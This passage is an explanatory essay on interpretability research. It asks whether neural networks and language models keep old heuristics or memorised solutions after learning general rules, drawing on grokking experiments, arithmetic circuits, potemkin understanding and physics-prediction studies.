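People also use the term "double dissociation" when they haven't removed or changed anything. For example, *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) claims one between two directions in the activity of language models processing moral arguments. In one model, the first direction correlated at 0.90 with whether an argument appealed to rules or to consequences, and at 0.03 with whether it was for or against the action. For the second direction, those correlations were 0.02 and 0.86. This shows that the model encodes the two properties in different directions, but not that one could remove either without damaging the other.

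### What interference rules out

Interference between old and new knowledge is evidence against sealed compartments. If a gate sent each question to only one store, the other store could not affect the answer. In the worked example of competition, the new rule alone would give "keeps moving" a probability of 95 per cent, but the old rule lowers it to 73 per cent. The human lag is some evidence against sealed compartments for the same reason, although the time people need to choose between compartments might also explain it.

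Training can also reveal interference. Bullinaria describes a network partway through learning to read English words aloud. Further practice on "dint" improved its pronunciation of "tint", because both words need the same changes to the weights for "-int". Practice on "pint" made its pronunciation of "tint" worse, and practice on "comb" hardly affected it. An experimenter could test the two rules of motion in the same way, by training a network on push-rule cartoons alone and checking whether its answers to exam questions get worse. If they do, the two rules must share some weights, or at least a gate.

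Interference doesn't rule out separate stores. A gate set to 0.4 instead of 0 would let both stores contribute, which would look like competition in the network's behavior. A lack of interference doesn't establish separate stores either, because an overwritten rule can't interfere with anything. Only the double dissociation directly tests whether the stores are separate, so it has its own column in the table below. In the table, "control" means a network that had the same training in Newton's mechanics but never learned the push rule.

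| Account | Change the context | Probe for the old rule | Remove the new contribution | Teach the old rule again | Double dissociation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | New answer stays | No better than on the control | Old answer does not return | No faster than the control | No, because only one rule is left |
| Suppression | New answer stays | Better than on the control | Old answer returns only if the new part was cancelling it, or if the experimenter restores the old readout | Faster | Possible, but the account does not require it |
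| Gated stores | Answer switches in contexts named in advance | Better than on the control, perhaps only in some contexts | Old answer stays in its own contexts and does not spread to others | Faster, perhaps through a change in the gate alone | Yes |
| Competition | Probabilities may shift, and both rules still contribute | Better than on the control | Old answer wins | Faster | Only if the two contributions come from different parts |
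| Patchwork | Answers change case by case and fit neither rule | Succeeds on some cases and fails on others | Only some cases change | Faster for some cases only | Between single shortcuts, not between two general rules |

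## Does a memorised solution survive when a network discovers a general rule?

Some small networks memorise their training examples first and learn the general rule behind them only much later, a pattern researchers call *grokking*. In networks trained on simple arithmetic, researchers can see unusually clearly how one solution takes over from another, because they know what the general rule looks like inside the network and can measure it directly. The network's answers to the training examples don't reveal the change, because they stay correct throughout.

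A memorised table of answers differs somewhat from a heuristic like the push rule, which covers pucks the network has not seen and contradicts Newton's laws for some of them. The table covers only the training examples, where it agrees with the general rule, and gives more or less arbitrary answers everywhere else. Ordinary grokking therefore shows what happens to an old solution that has become unnecessary. Experiments in which some of the training answers are wrong come closer to a conflict between the old solution and the new rule.

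### Addition on a circle

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, the answer to 60 + 70 is 17. The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with a single layer. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of these right, but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training examples (*epochs*), each a single gradient step, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

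The weights revealed the method. Imagine the 113 numbers evenly spaced around a circle, like the hours on a clock, so that adding b means turning through b's angle. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle and combines them with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

Here w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k, the *frequency*, sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes. The network then gives each possible answer c a score containing the term cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest, at 1, when c is correct.

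One frequency isn't enough to separate the right answer from every wrong one. With k = 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 on 60 + 70, almost the same as the right answer's score of 1. With k = 35, it scores −0.990. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer and 0.008 for the wrong one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies, and four others that started from different random weights used three or four.

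### Measuring the rule and the table separately

The rule uses so few frequencies that an experimenter can separate its contribution from everything else. A Fourier transform expresses the network's scores for all pairs as a sum of waves. The *restricted loss* is the network's loss when the experimenter keeps only the waves that the rule uses. If it is low, the rule works. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when the experimenter removes only those waves. A memorised table follows no regular wave, so its contribution should be spread over all of them and mostly survive the removal. If the excluded loss is low, the network can still answer the training examples from the table, without the rule.

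Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The network had largely learned the rule before its answers to new pairs improved. During circuit formation, it came to rely on the rule for the training examples, but what remained of the memorised table still interfered with its answers to new pairs. All five networks finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

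The rise in excluded loss is good evidence that the table stopped producing answers, but it doesn't quite show that the table was gone. Excluded loss measures only what reaches the final scores, so the weights could still contain a table that later parts of the calculation didn't use.

*Weight decay* makes such a dormant table unlikely. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so the gradient step becomes

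w → (1 − ηλ)w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where λ sets the strength of the decay. (The program used a refinement of the gradient term, but the shrinking works in the same way.) Unlike an ordinary gradient step, this one wears away whatever the training examples no longer support. With Nanda's settings, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, an unsupported weight loses 0.1 per cent of its size at each step. Over the 4,600 epochs of cleanup, it would shrink to about 1 per cent of its original size.

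The sum of the squared weights fell sharply during cleanup, and networks in these experiments did not grok without weight decay or some other *regularisation*, meaning a constraint that discourages complicated solutions. Some residue remained at the end of training, since removing everything except the rule's waves still reduced the loss by 70 per cent, but the loss was already so small that this hardly mattered. These results fit overwriting better than suppression.

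### Why weight decay favours the rule

Weight decay shrinks the weights behind the rule too, so there must be a reason why the rule survives. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the rule gets more out of its weights. Once a network has every training answer right, it can still lower its loss by giving those answers higher scores. Higher scores need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. The total that training tries to reduce is

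loss on the examples + α · ½‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the rule can reach a certain score with weights of size 1, while the table needs weights of size 2. The penalty is then 0.5α for the rule and 2α for the table. Training can lower the total by strengthening the rule and weakening the table, even though both give the right answers. Varma and colleagues call the circuit that gives larger scores for the same weight size more *efficient*.

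A simple simulation with these sizes reproduced the delayed improvement. When the rule had a size of 4 instead, it never took over. When the two circuits learned equally fast, the rule dominated from the start and there was no delay.

The amount of training data matters because each new example adds an entry to the table, while the rule already covers it. The table is more efficient for a handful of examples, but the rule becomes more efficient by the time there are thousands. The *critical dataset size* is the point at which they are equally efficient. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which they could only memorise, and others on so much correct data that almost all of their output came from the rule. As the number of examples grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, and the others did not. The results varied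 a good deal between networks with different random starting weights, so the critical size isn't the same for all of them.

The theory doesn't explain every case of grokking, since some networks grok without weight decay, usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest that ordinary gradient training also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly.

### Does ungrokking bring back an old memory?

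If the theory is right, a network should abandon the rule when most of its training examples are taken away. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training on subsets of between 390 and 1,494. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the pairs left out collapsed while accuracy on the training examples stayed perfect, an effect they named *ungrokking*. As the theory predicted, the subset size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

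Fresh learning explains this better than the return of an old habit. These networks started with every possible pair in their training data, and Nanda and colleagues found that networks with plenty of data learn the rule without a separate period of memorisation. So the networks that ungrokked had probably never relied on a memorised table. In another network, which did memorise first, the table's measured contribution to the right answer had fallen to about zero by epoch 4,000. The true contribution may have been higher, because the measure tends to underestimate what a network has memorised.

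To test retention properly, an experimenter would need to tell old memories from new ones. They could train a network on a few hundred pairs with arbitrary wrong answers, then on correct data until it grokked, and then teach it the old wrong answers again along with an equal number of new ones. If the network learned the old ones faster, it had kept something of them. Ungrokking alone can't show this, because its memorised answers are all correct and the network could have learned them at any time.

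The rule did persist, and in this experiment it was the older of the two solutions. After further training on 800 to 1,000 examples, some networks that had learned the rule on the full data still got about 70 per cent of the other pairs right. A network that started from random weights reached the same accuracy with about 2,000 examples. Earlier learning therefore had a lasting effect. But the rule was still useful for the smaller set of examples, so the result doesn't show that networks keep knowledge that no longer helps them.

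A network can lose a general rule even when its training data doesn't change. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks whose accuracy on new examples fell substantially when training continued long after they had grokked. When a network that had learned a rule starts giving wrong answers, an old memorised solution may not be the cause.

### When the memorised answers contradict the rule

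In the cases so far, the table and the rule agree on the training examples, so the network can drop the table and still get them right. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) made the two disagree. They trained a network to add numbers modulo 97, using half of the possible pairs, and replaced 35 per cent of the training answers with random ones. The network had to memorise those pairs to get a perfect training score.

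Without weight decay, the network learned both. It reproduced the wrong answers and still got nearly all the new pairs right.

The network had a single layer of 500 neurons, small units that each combine the inputs in their own way and pass on one number. In some neurons the weights rose and fell in a regular wave, as the rule requires, and in others they were irregular. To rank the neurons, Doshi and colleagues broke each one's weights into waves with strengths u₁, u₂ and so on, and calculated

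Σu⁴ / (Σu²)².

This equals 1 if a single wave accounts for all the weights and 1/97 if the strength is spread evenly over 97 waves. Most neurons fell clearly into a high group or a low group.

The experimenters then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the most irregular neurons, the network gradually lost the wrong answers but still got new pairs right. When they started with the most regular, it lost the rule and kept the wrong answers. This double dissociation is fairly convincing evidence for separate stores in this network, because the experimenters ranked the neurons only by the pattern of their weights, not by their effect on the answers.

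The rule and the memorised exceptions compete in this network. Its output is the sum of what all the neurons contribute, and on the pairs with wrong answers the memorising neurons outweigh those that carry out the rule. This also looks like context gating, because the pair of numbers determines whether the answer comes from the rule or from a memorised exception, but no part of the network selects between the two.

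With the same data, the outcome depended on the strength of weight decay:

| Weight decay | Wrong training answers | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The network reproduces them | Nearly all right |
| 5 | The network reproduces some and corrects others | Nearly all right |
| 15 | The network corrects them | All right |
| 20 | The network corrects them, then fails on everything | Right at first, then at chance |

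With the penalty on the weights set to 15, the network's training score settled at about 65 per cent, because it gave the true answer wherever the training data had a false one. It had learned the false answers first and dropped them later. At 20, the penalty eventually shrank all the weights towards zero, and the network lost the rule along with everything else it had learned.

Dropout, a kind of regularisation that switches off neurons at random during training, worked much like weight decay. Irregular neurons turned into regular ones, which amounts to overwriting. *BatchNorm*, another kind, rescales each neuron's activity. It left the irregular neurons in place and reduced their output, which is closer to suppression. Two networks could therefore both correct the false answers even though only one still had the neurons that memorise.

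### How cleanly do the two separate?

Later experiments suggest that the same neurons can hold both the memorised answers and the general rule. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on data in which up to 80 per cent of the answers were wrong. At that level the networks did poorly on new pairs, but their accuracy became nearly perfect when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron's weights. The networks had therefore learned the rule, although the memorised answers had hidden it. The remaining waves still reproduced much of the wrong data and were little use on new pairs.

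Removing whole neurons improved accuracy somewhat, especially when fewer of the answers were wrong, but never brought it close to the level reached by filtering the waves. Liu and Lu conclude that the rule is spread across the network and mixed with the memorised answers inside individual neurons. Doshi's result may be cleaner partly because of a simpler type of neuron and a smaller share of wrong answers.

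Whether the memorised solution and the general rule still have separate stores depends on what counts as a part of the network. Sorting by wave separates them fairly well, even within a neuron. But the waves in a neuron affect one another when it computes its output, so the outputs of the two filtered networks don't add up to the output of the original. The method also requires knowing beforehand that the rule is made of waves, and nobody has such a description of the push rule in a language model.

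In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) found a hidden rule in networks that trained on 30 per cent of the pairs, with 30 per cent of the answers wrong. These networks got 0.40 per cent of the other pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Swaroop replaced each neuron's weights with perfectly regular waves that had the same frequency and position as the neuron's main wave, and the rebuilt networks got 95.8 per cent right. The procedure also recovered a good part of the rule from networks that had only just memorised their examples, so learning the rule must have begun during memorisation.

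These results are strong evidence that the networks contained information about the rule, but weaker evidence that they had a working rule, because Swaroop supplied the shape of the waves and discarded everything that didn't fit it. Linear probes have the same limitation. In both studies the memorised answers controlled the output and the general rule was hidden, whereas a physicist who has suppressed an old intuition answers with the rule.

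### What leads to cleanup and what to coexistence

The training data seem to matter most. If all the answers are correct, a network that has found the rule no longer needs a table of memorised answers, and even mild weight decay will gradually remove it. If some answers contradict the rule, the network must memorise them to reach a perfect training score. The rule and the memorised answers should then coexist, unless something penalises memorisation too heavily. The second case may be more relevant to language models, since their training text supports both the push rule and Newton's principle.

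Weight decay favours the general rule only when the training data contain enough correct examples. Swaroop's networks had weight decay and still failed on new pairs once enough of the training answers were wrong. Doshi's networks succeeded with an even larger share of wrong answers, but they trained on half of all pairs instead of 30 per cent. They also used a different loss and a different type of neuron, so the two studies' weight-decay settings aren't directly comparable.

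The *learning rule*, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, also matters. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, found that addition networks grokked with most of the learning rules they tried. With a few others, including *feedback alignment*, which passes errors back through fixed random weights, the networks memorised the examples, but their accuracy on new pairs was still near zero after 15,000 epochs. These networks had much more weight in directions that don't affect the training answers. Weight decay normally removes such weight, but a learning rule that doesn't follow the true gradient can keep adding it back.

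Shrinkage alone does not prove that an old solution has gone. *MINAR* (2026) describes a network that learned the Bellman-Ford method for finding shortest paths. By about epoch 1,000 it handled new cases well, but regularisation kept trimming the circuit until about epoch 3,000. This removed parts of the working method, not an earlier heuristic. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) measured how many independent directions the weights use. This number fell by 10.5 per cent in one type of network that grokked and by 1.1 per cent in networks that memorised random answers. But in transformers it also fell by 15 to 23 per cent in runs that memorised without finding the rule.

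### The same rule in 154 neurons or 254

Where a network stores its rule also depends on how it learned. Sager and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 31, with 256 neurons in the layer they measured. For each neuron they took the size a of its outgoing weights and calculated an effective number of neurons,

(Σa)² / Σa².

Four equal neurons give an effective number of 4, while two equal neurons and two with no outgoing weights give 2. With a standard learning rule, the effective number was about 154, and about 84 neurons did almost nothing. When the experimenters changed only the learning signal, giving every neuron one of the same strength, the effective number rose to about 254. Both kinds of network used the same waves to add, and their accuracy on new pairs differed by only about two percentage points.

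Switching a grokked network to the equalised signal also spread out the rule it had already learned. The effective number rose from about 60 per cent of the layer to over 95 per cent within 300 epochs, while accuracy on new pairs stayed above 98 per cent. A circuit's size and location therefore depend on the training method as well as the task. All the training answers were correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same change would mix a rule with memorised exceptions. It does show that two networks with the same knowledge can respond very differently to damage. The concentrated network could lose its weakest 62 per cent of neurons and still get 90 per cent of new pairs right, but the spread-out one could lose only 20 per cent.

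The two kinds of network also learned subtraction at different speeds, which complicates any test that treats fast relearning as a sign of retention. Subtraction needs the same waves as addition, combined differently. The concentrated network learned it in 640 epochs, compared with 1,410 for a network that started from scratch. The spread-out network took 1,540, although it had the same waves. Much of the concentrated network's advantage came from its idle neurons. In a further set of runs, removing them did not change its accuracy on addition, but lengthened the time it then took to learn subtraction from 652 to 1,204 epochs. Fast relearning may therefore reflect idle neurons rather than retention, and a network that has kept what it needs may still relearn slowly. A fair control network would have to match the tested network in idle neurons as well as in training history.

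## Do language models use the principles they can state, or older shortcuts?

Unlike the small networks that learn modular addition, a large language model can explain how to add as well as do it, so researchers can compare its explanation with its calculation. If the two differ, the model can state a rule that it doesn't use, at least for that sum. The difference doesn't show whether the model uses an older rule instead, which is harder to determine.

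### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, answers "95" when someone asks it for 36 + 59 in one word. If then asked how it got the answer, it describes the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

Researchers at Anthropic traced how the model calculated 36 + 59 and found that it used a different method, with two paths running in parallel. They broke the model's internal activity into *features*, patterns that each respond to some recognisable property of the text, and followed how the features strengthened one another on the way to the answer. One path estimated the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other used only the last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number closest to 92 that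 ends in 5.

The last-digit feature is also active in texts without a plus sign. In one list of references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal that started around 1960, and the feature helped it arrive at 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So the model does use this feature to add, and does so in a wide range of texts.

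Calling the two paths shortcuts and carrying the principle is misleading, because the last-digit rule is exact for all whole numbers and never contradicts carrying. The example shows a gap between what the model states and what it does, but it doesn't show that a heuristic persisted after the model learned a principle that contradicts it. The model probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to add because that helped it predict numbers. Training doesn't force these two skills to match. The example also doesn't show that the model can't carry. If it wrote out its working before answering, it could follow the schoolbook method one digit at a time.

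### Many narrow rules for arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a more fragmented mechanism in four other models, including Llama 3 8B. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components mattered, they ran a different sum, such as 21 + 17, and copied one component's activity from that run into the original run. They then checked whether the probability of the original answer, 158, fell and that of the other answer, 38, rose. The circuit they found in Llama accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on these sums. In the later layers, it needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent.

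Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain range. Each adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues could sort 91 per cent of the most important neurons into types like these. They call this collection a bag of heuristics, and it closely resembles the patchwork of narrow shortcuts that might stand in for Newton's principle.

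To check that the neurons produce the answers, the researchers switched off one type at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted the type fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other sums. The model still got most answers right because it uses several types of neuron for every sum. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers chose which neurons to switch off for each sum. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

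On average, the sums that Llama got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but together those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. So the model's mistakes did not come from a lack of matching heuristics.

This is also one of the few studies that looked for an older mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia saved during training, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The heuristics developed gradually, and removing them badly damaged the model's arithmetic at every stage, so they don't seem to have replaced an earlier method. However, step 23,000 was the first saved copy that did arithmetic well, so the study would have missed an earlier method that mostly gave wrong answers.

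On this evidence, these models had shortcuts from early on and never replaced them with a general method, so the study can't show whether models keep old shortcuts after learning a new method. The models also read a number like 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that the results might differ for models that read single digits.

### Explaining a concept and then misusing it

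Outside arithmetic, a model's answers can themselves show a gap between stating a principle and applying it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that examiners can test people with only a few questions because someone who can define a haiku, for example, can usually recognise and write one. That inference fails for a model that can define a concept perfectly and still misuse it. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the legend.

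"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example, and edit one so that it did or didn't qualify. On concepts they had defined correctly, the models got a little over a quarter of the classification questions wrong, where guessing would get half wrong. (The paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1.) They failed 40 per cent of the time both when producing examples and when editing them. For example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that they did not rhyme.

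Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood these concepts would not make such mistakes, but they support this with examples rather than by testing people on the same questions. Some of the failures may also be slips in carrying out a task, as when a person who knows what a sonnet is miscounts the lines.

Their next experiment bears more directly on old intuitions, which should produce consistent errors. A person who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will write every haiku that way and accept other people's five-eight-five poems. To test for this consistency, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. The models contradicted themselves 11 per cent of the time on average, with GPT-4o at 32 per cent and o3-mini at under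 2 per cent.

These contradictions can't come from one steady misconception. But Gemini 2.0 contradicted itself in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and still misclassified 27 per cent of the examples from other sources, so steady misconceptions could explain many of its errors. A model's own examples may also be easier to classify, because it tends to pick typical ones. But few people have an everyday intuition about Shakespearean sonnets or Pareto optimality. If a model has a steady misconception about them, it is more likely to have learned the definition badly than to have kept an older belief after learning the definition well.

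The experiment included a few *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself about its own examples, but it got 39 per cent of the production tasks and 52 per cent of the editing tasks wrong, which was no better than the average. In a further test, each model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them both correctly and with deliberate small errors, and then graded the answers. The grades from o3-mini were wrong about a third of the time. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

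### Orbits without Newton's law

Physics offers a sharper test, because the principle is a formula. Johannes Kepler worked out in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, and could predict their positions very well without knowing why. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force between the sun and the planet,

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits makes the same step.

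Researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the sun and planets over time. It predicted new positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation in the true values that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it on a few true forces and tested it on the rest. A network that already computes forces should need very few examples, but this one predicted the remaining forces badly.

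Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, and none resembled Newton's. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

in which the distance plays no part at all. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times, so the procedure does work when the law is there to find.

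They conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. That may be too strong, because a search program will return some formula for any set of numbers, however noisy. The five strange formulas may only mean that the predictions were poor in slightly different ways. The failure to find Newton's law is a firmer result than the differences between the formulas.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) suggest a mundane cause for the failure. Vafa's network read each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. It began training with no information that token 3,000 lies next to token 3,001, and it never fully learned this. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the network's token representations with an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can hardly compute distances, let alone the forces that depend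 on them.

Liu and colleagues trained networks on positions given as ordinary numbers, and varied how many past positions each network received. They then used probes to look for forces and for the dimensions of the ellipse.

| Positions the network could see | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions are enough for Newton's method, which requires only the planet's current position and velocity. With a hundred, a network can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done, and this gave better long-range predictions. In these simulations the force depends only on the planet's position, which every network receives as input, so a probe can partly predict the force from that input alone. The figure of 0.9 for forces in the long-memory network therefore doesn't show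 that it also kept a weaker Newtonian method.

Together, the two studies show that a network can predict very well without the principle, and that the reason can be how it receives its data rather than interference from an earlier method. No network in either study learned one method and then a better one.

Language models, by contrast, have been trained on many texts that contain Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading reasoning models of mid-2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet in orbit, with the strength of the gravitational force given for ten of them, and had to predict the rest. The prompt did not say what the numbers represented. Most of the predictions were poor.

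The arithmetic is easy once one recognises the law, because within one solar system only the distance changes. In the example that Vafa and colleagues print, the planet starts about 27.0 units from the sun with a value of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ and ends about 25.6 units away, so the last value should be

2.9 × 10⁻⁵ × (27.0 / 25.6)² ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

The models evidently did not identify the law as relevant. They might have done much better if the prompt had labelled the numbers as forces. Similarly, Egan's Lucille recognised the name Gretl only when someone else said it. Running the test with and without the word "forces" would show whether the models lacked the principle or only failed to use it.

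### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

None of these tests includes an everyday intuition that competes with the right answer. The Cognitive Reflection Test, a standard test in psychology, does. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to find the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10.

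Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, gave language models questions of this kind, along with semantic illusions. A classic illusion asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and people answer "two" although it was Noah. GPT-3 made errors much like people's, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 largely avoided them. An earlier version of the work, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022), reports the same change.

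Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4 doesn't show what happened to the intuition, because they are different networks rather than one network before and after learning a rule. GPT-4 may never have had the intuition, or may have suppressed it. It may also have memorized the answers, since the bat-and-ball question appears in many books and web pages.

Changing the question can tell these possibilities apart:

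| Version of the question | Right answer | Answer by simple subtraction | Remembered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.10 together, bat costs $1 more | 5 cents | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| $1.30 together, bat costs $1 more | 15 cents | 30 cents | 5 cents |
| $1.10 together, bat costs $1 | 10 cents | 10 cents | 5 cents |

The original question can't separate reasoning from memory, because both give 5 cents. With a total of $1.30, reasoning, memory and intuition each give a different answer. In the last version, the intuitive answer is right, and a model that says "5 cents" has repeated the well-known answer to the original puzzle. That would be a failure to adapt, but it would be evidence against a surviving intuition, because the remembered answer is the one that corrects the intuition.

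*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), reports that language models often stick to patterns they learned earlier when the context calls for something else. Some of the clearest cases come from puzzles about what other people believe, such as what someone will expect to find in a closed container with the wrong label. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini solved many of the standard puzzles but became unreliable after simple changes. If the container is transparent, the label should no longer mislead anyone, but a model that relies on the familiar version of the puzzle may answer as if it did.

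Song and colleagues also report that biases developers reduced in one context often return in another. This fits the view that a model keeps both the old bias and the new rule, and that context determines which it uses. It fits equally well with training that taught the better answer only in the contexts it covered and left the model's habits elsewhere unchanged. In that case, the bias's return wouldn't show that old habits survive learning a new principle, because the model never learned the general principle.

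### Physics misconceptions

The Force Concept Inventory is a multiple-choice test of Newton's mechanics whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions, including the idea that a moving object carries a force with it. *How understanding large language models can inform the use of ChatGPT* (Polverini and Gregorcic, 2023) collects the early results. The first version of ChatGPT scored 50 to 60 per cent, about as well as students at the start of a course. ChatGPT with GPT-4 scored between 90 and 100 per cent, like an expert, and its answers hardly varied between attempts.

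The particular wrong options a model picks are better evidence of old intuitions than its total score. If the earlier model's errors clustered on the options that fit the impetus theory, it had something like the students' intuition, but if they were spread evenly over the wrong options, it was guessing. Its answers also changed noticeably when people repeated the test, which looks more like guessing than a settled belief, although two competing beliefs of similar strength would also make its answers vary.

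Polverini and Gregorcic did not use the inventory, because it had probably been part of GPT-4's training data. They found GPT-4 quite unreliable in May 2023 on mostly original questions that needed physical understanding but little calculation. Changing the prompt could improve its answers considerably. When a new wording alone turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model must already have had much of the knowledge it needed. But the improvement could come from hints in the prompt or from the model working step by step, and neither explanation requires the new wording to have suppressed an old intuition.

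Wording can strongly influence a model's output. GPT-3 continued "In physics, force is" with a definition about interactions that change motion, and "In law, force is" with one about coercion. Both definitions are correct in their own field, so GPT-3 was not choosing between a heuristic and a principle.

### Does an intuitive answer appear first inside the model?

The delay in people's answers suggests that the intuitive answer comes to mind first and they then override it. Experimenters can look for the same sequence across a network's layers. They use a probe or the model's own last layer to turn the activity at each layer into an answer, then check whether the intuitive answer scores higher in the middle layers and the right one scores higher later.

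Nikankin and colleagues tested where the right answer to an arithmetic problem appears in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. A probe could find it only from layer 16 onwards. But they trained the probe to find right answers, on problems that the model got right, so it could not have shown whether a wrong answer appeared in an earlier layer.

Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a closer parallel. When it completes the expression (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering "9", but features that respond to the rest of the expression lead it to use 9 as a step towards 27. So context can stop the model from outputting an answer that some of its features promote. But the 9 isn't a misconception, because the model needs it to reach 27.

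The bat-and-ball question has the same problem. One correct way to find the price of the ball is to subtract $1 from $1.10 and halve the result, which produces 10 cents as an intermediate step. Finding "10 cents" in the middle layers would therefore prove very little. A better question from the same test asks when lily pads that double in area every day, and cover a lake in 48 days, covered half of it. People are tempted to say 24 days, but the right answer is 47, and working it out doesn't involve 24. If "24" were the leading answer in the middle layers, that would be much better evidence of an intuition that later layers suppress, especially if it no longer led in a version where the pads grew by a fixed area each day and half the total number of days wasn't 24.

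Shtulman and Valcarcel's matched statements would suit this method. An experimenter could give a model "rocks are composed of matter" and "air is composed of matter" and record the layer at which "true" becomes and remains the model's leading answer. If that happened later for statements that clash with intuition, across many subjects and with equally familiar wording, the model would show something like the human delay. For a reasoning model, the length of its reasoning before it answers would give another rough measure of time. Either result would help show whether the model retains the intuition, but not where it stores it.

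### Missing principle or surviving intuition?

A sceptic can explain almost every failure described here without assuming that an old intuition survived. The model may have learned the definition, the famous puzzle or the formula, but never the general principle. This is clearly the better explanation for the orbit network, and at least the simpler one for sonnets and game theory.

Errors that follow an intuition don't show whether a model also has the correct principle, because a model with only the intuition would make them too. A more useful test is to remove part of the model and see what remains. Suppose a puck leaves a player's stick at 3 metres per second on frictionless ice. By Newton's principle, it travels 30 metres in 10 seconds, but under the push rule it stops long before that. If a model gives the push rule's answer, the experimenter can look for the components that favour stopping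 and switch them off, without any further training. The model should then answer "30 metres" if it has the principle. Otherwise its answers should scatter, because switching off components can't give it a principle it lacks.

The shopping trolley can serve as the control here too, since it should still stop on rough ground. If the model's answer for the trolley is now also 30 metres, the removal has only made the model multiply the two numbers in the question, or ignore friction.

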